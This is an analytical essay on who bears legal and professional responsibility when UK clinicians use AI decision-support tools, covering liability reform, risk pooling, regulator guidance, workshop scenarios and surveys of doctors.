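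The taskforce's 2026 statement gives patients a better chance of succeeding in claims against developers. As A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains, the developer of a specialised tool for reading scans may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain errors that radiologists would find hard to detect and that would cause harm. This is very close to the foreseeability argument in the *Bioethics* paper. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe such a duty for uses that it couldn't foresee.

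It is still difficult for a patient to bring a claim over decision support. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A system that only advises a doctor can do little without human input, so its developer is less likely to be liable.

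The taskforce also suggests that developers who send out updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. That could discourage updates, although A&O Shearman thinks leaving a known problem alone would carry the greater legal risk. The difficulty doesn't arise under the Bristol argument, because the developer's duty begins when it sets out to influence care, and an update is just one way of fulfilling it.

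An injured patient might also have a product liability claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. They would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the producer was careless. But the Act was written for physical goods, and generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. Clyde & Co suggest that it might cover radiology equipment with built-in AI but probably not a chatbot that a clinician consults. A patient's rights could therefore depend on whether the hospital bought the algorithm as part of a scanner or as a separate program, a difference that doesn't matter morally.

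The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, is reviewing the Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The commission's consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. According to its *Product liability*, the commission proposes to count software and AI systems as products however a supplier delivers them. Under the proposals, a court could presume that a product was defective where proof is exceptionally difficult, unless the producer showed otherwise. The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to change the law.

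Patients in Northern Ireland may gain a claim against AI developers before patients elsewhere in the UK do. The Medical Protection Society expects the European Union's new Product Liability Directive to apply there from 9 December 2026, because of post-Brexit trading arrangements. The directive treats software as a product and forbids companies to exclude their liability by contract.

Even with these changes, the patient from the skin clinic might not succeed. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. Software that recognises skin cancer better than most doctors will still miss some cancers, and a court might decide that it is not defective. If the doctor had relied on it reasonably, the patient could lose against both the doctor and the developer, and would have to claim that the hospital breached its own duty.

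### Risk pooling

In 2020, Smith and Fotheringham proposed a different remedy, an insurance scheme called a risk pool. Everyone with a duty of care, including the developer and the clinical users, would join the pool before a hospital starts using a system. An injured patient would claim from the pool instead of having to prove who was negligent. A court could later examine each party's legal position, and each would contribute according to its liability. Smith suggests that contributions could also reflect ethical considerations, and that the parties could adjust them as case law developed.

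The main advantage of pooling is that the patient doesn't have to wait while the others argue about their shares. It would also give developers a financial reason to make their systems safer and train users properly. Individual clinicians would have less incentive, at least in the NHS, where employers already pay the damages and would presumably pay the contributions too.

Smith prefers a separate pool for each system because it would be simpler and more transparent than a large pool covering several developers. But a separate pool could more easily run out of money. Insurance works best when only a few members claim at once, but software that misreads a certain kind of rash may do so in every hospital that uses it. The claims could then arrive together, with no contributions from other systems to help pay them.

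A risk pool also does not help a doctor facing fitness to practise proceedings. Fotheringham and Smith call for legal reform to consider pooling alongside detailed professional guidance, but the wording of that guidance could undo some of what they want to achieve. One item in the PEG-AI survey would make professionals responsible for their use of AI "and the effects of that use". Read literally, this includes harm from an error no clinician could have detected, which is the burden Smith and colleagues call unjust.

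The two positions are compatible if "responsible" means partly responsible, but the item doesn't say so. Professional guidance also can't assign the remaining responsibility to developers, who aren't on any register. A tribunal reading only the guidance would find the clinician alone responsible. Smith and Ives could avoid this by limiting the item to effects that a clinician could reasonably have foreseen, which is the test in the *Bioethics* paper.

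### Liability sinks

A research team from York, Bradford and elsewhere reached a similar conclusion by watching clinicians work. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, a white paper funded by the Medical Protection Society's foundation, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks". The term, by analogy with a heat sink, describes someone who draws legal liability away from others who contributed to the harm.

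The team built mock-ups of a decision support tool based on six models, from ones that only presented information to ones that recommended a treatment or dealt with patients directly. Experienced NHS clinicians tried three of them in consultations with actors playing patients. They had to decide whether to move a patient with diabetes on to insulin, or whether to advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean section. Afterwards the researchers interviewed the clinicians and surveyed the actors. Both groups worried about what would happen if the clinician and the AI disagreed, and everyone thought the clinician would be liable whatever happened.

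That shows what people believe about the law, and the taskforce's statement suggests they are too pessimistic. Their belief still matters because clinicians who expect to be blamed may switch the tool off, as the paper's title suggests.

Lawton and colleagues want urgent reform of product liability, whereas the Bristol authors favour risk pooling. Until that reform comes, Lawton and colleagues recommend that AI tools give clinicians information instead of recommendations. Smith and colleagues had already doubted that this would be enough. They argue that a probability from an opaque calculation influences a doctor much as a recommendation does, because the doctor can't check it either.

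Both can be right, depending on the information the tool gives. If a tool marks a suspicious area on an X-ray, the radiologist can look at that area and form an opinion. A tool that reports a 4% risk of death from pneumonia also makes no recommendation, but it gives the doctor nothing to look at.

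## What UK regulators say, and whether existing standards are enough

UK regulators have published more about AI since Smith and colleagues asked in 2023 where the professional guidance was. The GMC now advises doctors on it, and the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacists, pharmacy technicians and pharmacies, also gives advice. The NMC is preparing to add AI to its Code. Most of the advice so far amounts to applying the standards clinicians already have.

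### What the regulators expect

The GMC treats AI like other medical devices in its question-and-answer page, *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*. It says doctors should use their professional judgement to apply *Good medical practice* and are responsible for the decisions they make using AI. They should work within the limits of their competence and speak up if a system may put patients at risk. They should also discuss the technology with patients, including its uncertainties and the alternatives.

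The GMC also partly divides responsibility. It expects those who created, tested or updated a system, "whether developers, employers or doctors", to remain responsible for that work once the system is in use, but it can enforce this only against doctors. Smith, Birchley and Ives had argued for a similar division of responsibility.

Paragraph 73 of the GMC's *Good medical practice* (2024 edition) requires doctors to report any incident in which a medical device endangered someone or could have done so. Devices here include "software, diagnostic tests, and digital tools", and the GMC counts tools that use AI among these. Smith and Ives wrote in 2025 that the professional codes do not mention AI. That is true of the wording of paragraph 73, but a doctor who failed to report a dangerous fault in an AI system would still breach it. However, the duty applies only after something has gone wrong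 or nearly gone wrong, and their complaint was mainly about guidance on how to use the software.

Paragraph 73 may also leave out some everyday software. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the MHRA has confirmed that some products that only transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Read strictly, the paragraph wouldn't require a doctor to report such a tool if it put a false diagnosis in the notes, though the general duty to raise concerns about patient safety would still apply.

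The GPhC issued a more detailed statement on 20 April 2026. According to Chemist and Druggist's *GPhC publishes new position statement on AI in pharmacy*, pharmacists and pharmacy technicians "remain personally accountable" for their practice when they use AI. They should know a tool's purpose and limitations, check its outputs for accuracy and bias, and explain to patients how AI is used in their care. The GPhC also regulates pharmacies, so it can make demands of their owners, who should vet each tool, train staff to use it and keep monitoring it. The GMC can't make such demands of hospitals because it doesn't regulate them.

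On 21 July 2026, the NMC's governing council approved a consultation on a new Code for nurses and midwives, with the safe and effective use of AI among the topics (NMC, 2026). The regulator planned to start the consultation in September, but by 19 November its *Future Standards* page gave the start date as the end of that month, to allow more time for feedback. The new Code is due in autumn 2027, according to the NMC's *Survey of nursing and midwifery workforce seeks views on AI and workplaces*. Until then, the nearly 868,000 people on the register have to work out for themselves what the current Code, which is more than ten years old, requires of them when they use AI.

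Employers can help clinicians apply existing standards to AI. Imperial College London's *AI professional standards* highlights existing duties in the NMC Code, such as using digital communication responsibly and respecting privacy, and also draws on the HCPC's standards of conduct. Radiographers, whom the HCPC registers, also have updated standards of proficiency, in force since September 2023. The workshop report by Smith and colleagues cites these as one of the few sources of guidance on AI for a particular profession.

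The statutory regulators have agreed on one common text about AI, *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in health and care professional education*. It concerns students and their teachers, so it isn't the shared clinical guidance that the 2023 paper called for, but it makes that proposal look more achievable.

### The case for relying on existing standards

Even without guidance on AI, the doctor in the skin clinic would have the same duties whether a person or a program made the first mistake. The doctor would have to work within their competence, both in reading the rash and in using the software. The rules on consent would require the doctor to be open with the patient about serious doubts over the diagnosis. The doctor would also have to keep accurate notes and, once the cancer came to light, the duty of candour would require an honest account of what had gone wrong.

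Rules about a particular technology also go out of date. The 2023 paper was about systems that advise on diagnosis and treatment, but in February 2026 the Professional Standards Authority asked its workshop to discuss transcription software and a dental clinic's chatbots. A guideline on image-reading software would be little use for either, but the duty to keep accurate records covers a transcript whether a person or software typed it. Guidance on AI in general may not help either. One person at the workshop warned that a text about all AI "risks genericising it to the point it stops saying anything".

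There is a further difficulty for anyone who wants more guidance, which is that it may not answer the question that the codes leave open. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) is a good test because it is more specific than the GMC's advice:

- Doctors should check any output for accuracy, "as far as is reasonably practicable", before using it in a patient's care or putting it in the records.
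- Doctors who reject a recommendation should write down why if this has significant implications for the patient.
- Patients should know when AI is being used in their care, and doctors must tell them explicitly about high-risk AI that influences clinical decisions.
- Doctors need consent if AI records the consultation or plays a significant role in diagnosis or treatment.

A doctor could not get all of the New Zealand council's guidance from a general code. The guidance covers conduct rather than how any product works, so it shouldn't date quickly. UK regulators could adopt similar rules on checking, notes and consent without much trouble. But neither the council nor the GMC gives a rule for when to reject an AI tool's recommendation. The view that existing standards are enough is most convincing on that point, because a regulator writing for every doctor can't know how reliable each tool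 is.

### Two cases from the workshop

Seventeen service users attended the Professional Standards Authority's online workshop, along with 16 people from regulators, one from an accredited register and four others. The organisers left out professionals who use AI because the MHRA's National Commission was holding separate events for their professional bodies. The workshop is therefore better evidence of what regulators and service users want than of clinicians' needs.

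In one of the five scenarios the groups discussed, a social worker uses an AI transcription tool to summarise a meeting with a service user called Kai. The summary wrongly records that Kai was having suicidal thoughts. The social worker has a heavy caseload, scans the text for a couple of minutes and submits it as the official record. Other professionals respond by calling Kai in for an urgent mental health assessment, which is distressing and unnecessary.

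The group discussing this case saw no new ethical problem. Anyone who signs off case notes has to make sure they are accurate, and professionals have long dictated notes for someone else to type. The comparison is imperfect because a typist might mishear a word but is unlikely to add a suicide risk that nobody mentioned. Still, the social worker was at the meeting and could have caught the error by reading the summary properly, so the existing duty to check the notes was enough to show what to do.

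The same group thought that guidance might also help social workers insist on enough time to check, because they could show it to employers who expected AI to save time. HSSIB, the national safety investigator for health services in England, has also begun looking at this kind of software in hospitals, where its effects on safety are "not fully understood", according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

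Existing duties settle much less in the case of Lewis, a diagnostic radiographer. An AI system flags an area on a CT scan as a tumour but can't explain why, and the area looks entirely clear to Lewis. The system may detect changes before a human can see them, hospital policy allows staff to follow its outputs, and the patient wants medication to stop the possible tumour from growing. Lewis and his colleagues have to choose between treating something they can't confirm and perhaps letting a cancer grow.

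Competence doesn't resolve this, because Lewis may have read the scan as well as anyone could. He can record the disagreement, and the team can explain the uncertainty to the patient, but the patient has already asked for treatment. Attendees sensibly recommended shared decision-making where uncertainty is high, though this passes the question to the patient, who knows even less than Lewis about whether the system is right. Under the New Zealand guidance, doctors should use AI only where they can accurately interpret its output for the individual patient. If Lewis followed that guidance, he probably wouldn't act on the flag, and the hospital would lose the early detection it may have bought the system for.

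The scenario makes the choice starker than it might be in practice, because it leaves out the option of repeating the scan soon after. To decide how soon to repeat it, or whether to treat at once, the team would need to know how often the system is right when it flags something experts can't see. The developer or the hospital might have that figure, but no code of conduct could provide it.

### Drift and blame

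After the pilot survey, Smith and Ives added drift to their draft guidance as something for clinicians to consider before using a system on a patient. When attendees discussed examples from that draft, one objected that it "does not feel fair for the individual professional to be responsible for this" and thought it was a matter for the organisation. That is the better view, although a clinician can still reasonably be expected to report outputs that look odd.

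Attendees were less clear about who should be blamed after harm. In one scenario, similar to the skin clinic case, a GP practice's AI tool rated a new patch on the arm of Maya, a patient with darker skin, as low concern. A clinician followed its advice, but the patch was an early melanoma. An audit found that the developer had trained the system mostly on images of lighter skin. Attendees thought developers should remain responsible after they hand a system over, but found it hard to imagine general guidance on who is always responsible.

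In Lewis's case, another group put most of the responsibility on the developer, some on the hospital and little on the radiographer, unless he had failed to follow guidance. Overall, attendees strongly wanted regulators to clarify who is responsible, but Smith and colleagues admit that the discussion produced no method for deciding it.

There was more agreement about learning from mistakes. Nearly everyone wanted professionals to be able to report problems without automatic punishment, although some worried that a no-fault culture would encourage people to accept AI outputs uncritically. The group discussing Kai's case thought the social worker was responsible for the inaccurate record but, given the pressure of work, might not deserve a sanction. This distinction is useful, and fitness to practise panels could draw it under their current standards.

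### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The workshop report's summary of key findings, which is meant to reflect the workshop discussion, includes the suggestion that guidance should start by helping professionals apply existing standards to AI instead of creating wholly new ethical principles. Giving their own view at the end of the report, Smith and colleagues also think that entirely new principles and standards are unlikely to be needed. They leave it to the law to determine exactly who is responsible for what.

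This differs considerably from the position Smith, Downer and Ives took in 2023, when they dismissed high-level guidelines as functionally useless and wanted enforceable standards. In the companion paper, Smith, Birchley and Ives hoped that professional guidance might also settle who was responsible for harm. Smith and Ives may have changed their minds, but the report was always likely to be more cautious than a journal article, because its two other authors were both from the Professional Standards Authority and it described a meeting where regulators made up over 40% of those present.

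The disagreement with the 2023 paper is also smaller than it looks. The workshop report still favours consistency between professions at a high level, with more detail for particular professions and uses. It still raises the concern that clinicians may have to use AI, be unable to challenge it and take all the blame. It also calls on regulators to set out when a professional might reasonably use or reject an AI output, which was the most important item on the 2023 list.

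Smith, Birchley and Ives suggest four conditions: a professional could have to confirm that the system is approved for the purpose, follow the guidance on using it, check the output for "face validity" (whether it looks plausible), and report errors and concerns. This would work well in the pneumonia example, because a low risk score for someone with asthma should look wrong to any doctor. It would also protect the doctor in the skin clinic, provided psoriasis was a plausible reading of the rash and the software was approved for that use.

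It wouldn't help Lewis, because a tumour he can't see fails the plausibility check whether or not it is there. A regulator could at least make clear that it would not sanction him for either choice if he had met the other conditions and told the team about his doubts. That would be new and valuable, and wouldn't require a new ethical principle.

### What doctors want, and what patients complain about

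In *Healthcare ethics and artificial intelligence* (2024), Warrington and Holm report an online survey of UK doctors, run between January and March 2024. Of the 272 responses, 211 were complete and came from people who said they were registered with the GMC. Of the 203 who answered the question, 192 agreed that there must be guidelines from the royal colleges on AI in their specialties. About three-quarters were worried about their legal responsibility if they used AI for diagnosis or treatment planning, and only 7% of respondents had any formal training in AI.

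Warrington and Holm conclude that their results support the 2023 paper, and they call on the GMC, among others, to write guidance. Their survey only partly supports this. They asked doctors about guidelines from the royal colleges and NICE, not from the GMC, and did not ask whether existing standards were enough. Few people will object to guidelines in the abstract. Nearly a third of the doctors were in the first stage of training after medical school, and those who said they knew more about AI were generally less keen on regulation.

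One result does point to a specific gap. Of the 70 doctors who had used AI for work, education or research, 26 had used it to write the reflective pieces that trainees must produce about their own practice. Some may have thought this no worse than using a spellchecker. The GPhC has since addressed a similar question by telling pharmacists not to use AI to create their full revalidation submissions, which are the evidence they provide to stay on the register.

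Doctors who had used AI in the previous year sounded more confident in interviews commissioned by the GMC. According to the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, many felt able to override an AI system and accepted that they remained responsible for the patient. Some wanted more guidance from regulators as the systems improve. The researchers recruited the interviewees from an earlier Alan Turing Institute survey in which only 29% of nearly 1,000 doctors had used AI, so they may have been more comfortable with it than most doctors. Many were also unsure which of their tools counted as AI, so they could miss guidance on AI because they didn't realise it applied to them.

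Regulators have received few complaints about clinicians' use of AI so far. The GMC received eight about alleged inappropriate use in 2025, each against a different doctor, according to figures published by HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health service managers. The GMC closed six at the first stage and investigated two. It received six more, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. The NMC received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026 by early July, and took one of the five to a full investigation.

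Eight complaints are very few beside the thousands of concerns the GMC receives each year, which gives some support to those who see no urgent need for new rules. But patients can't complain about a doctor's use of AI if they don't know about it, and the clinicians in Maya's and Kai's cases didn't realise at the time that anything was wrong. The figures also don't measure how often doctors avoid a useful tool because they fear the consequences. The NMC has had a clearer request from its professions and the public, since many of the more than 13,700 people who answered its 2025 survey wanted a greater focus on digital technologies.

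### The National Commission

The MHRA's National Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. Besides its proposals on approving and monitoring devices, it recommended a "shared-responsibility model". HTN reports that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would each have distinct responsibilities. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff aren't left to deal with everything that happens after a system goes into use. The Department of Health and Social Care would bring health organisations together to make sure patients have access to redress when care involving AI falls below a reasonable standard.

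According to the MHRA, the commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about individual AI devices, including adverse incidents. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the commission's technology working group, said that being honest about uncertainties would let clinicians judge when to question a system's outputs. Such information would help Lewis more than another statement of general principles if it showed how the system performed on scans like his.

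In the MHRA's announcement, Caroline Corby, chair of the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), said that professionals "need clarity about what is expected of them". The PSA is considering how to support a coordinated approach among the regulators it oversees, and says the Bristol research has informed its work with them. If hospitals and developers monitor their systems and publish how well they perform, existing standards will come much closer to being enough. Until then, a clinician can follow the code and still have little basis for deciding whether to trust an output.
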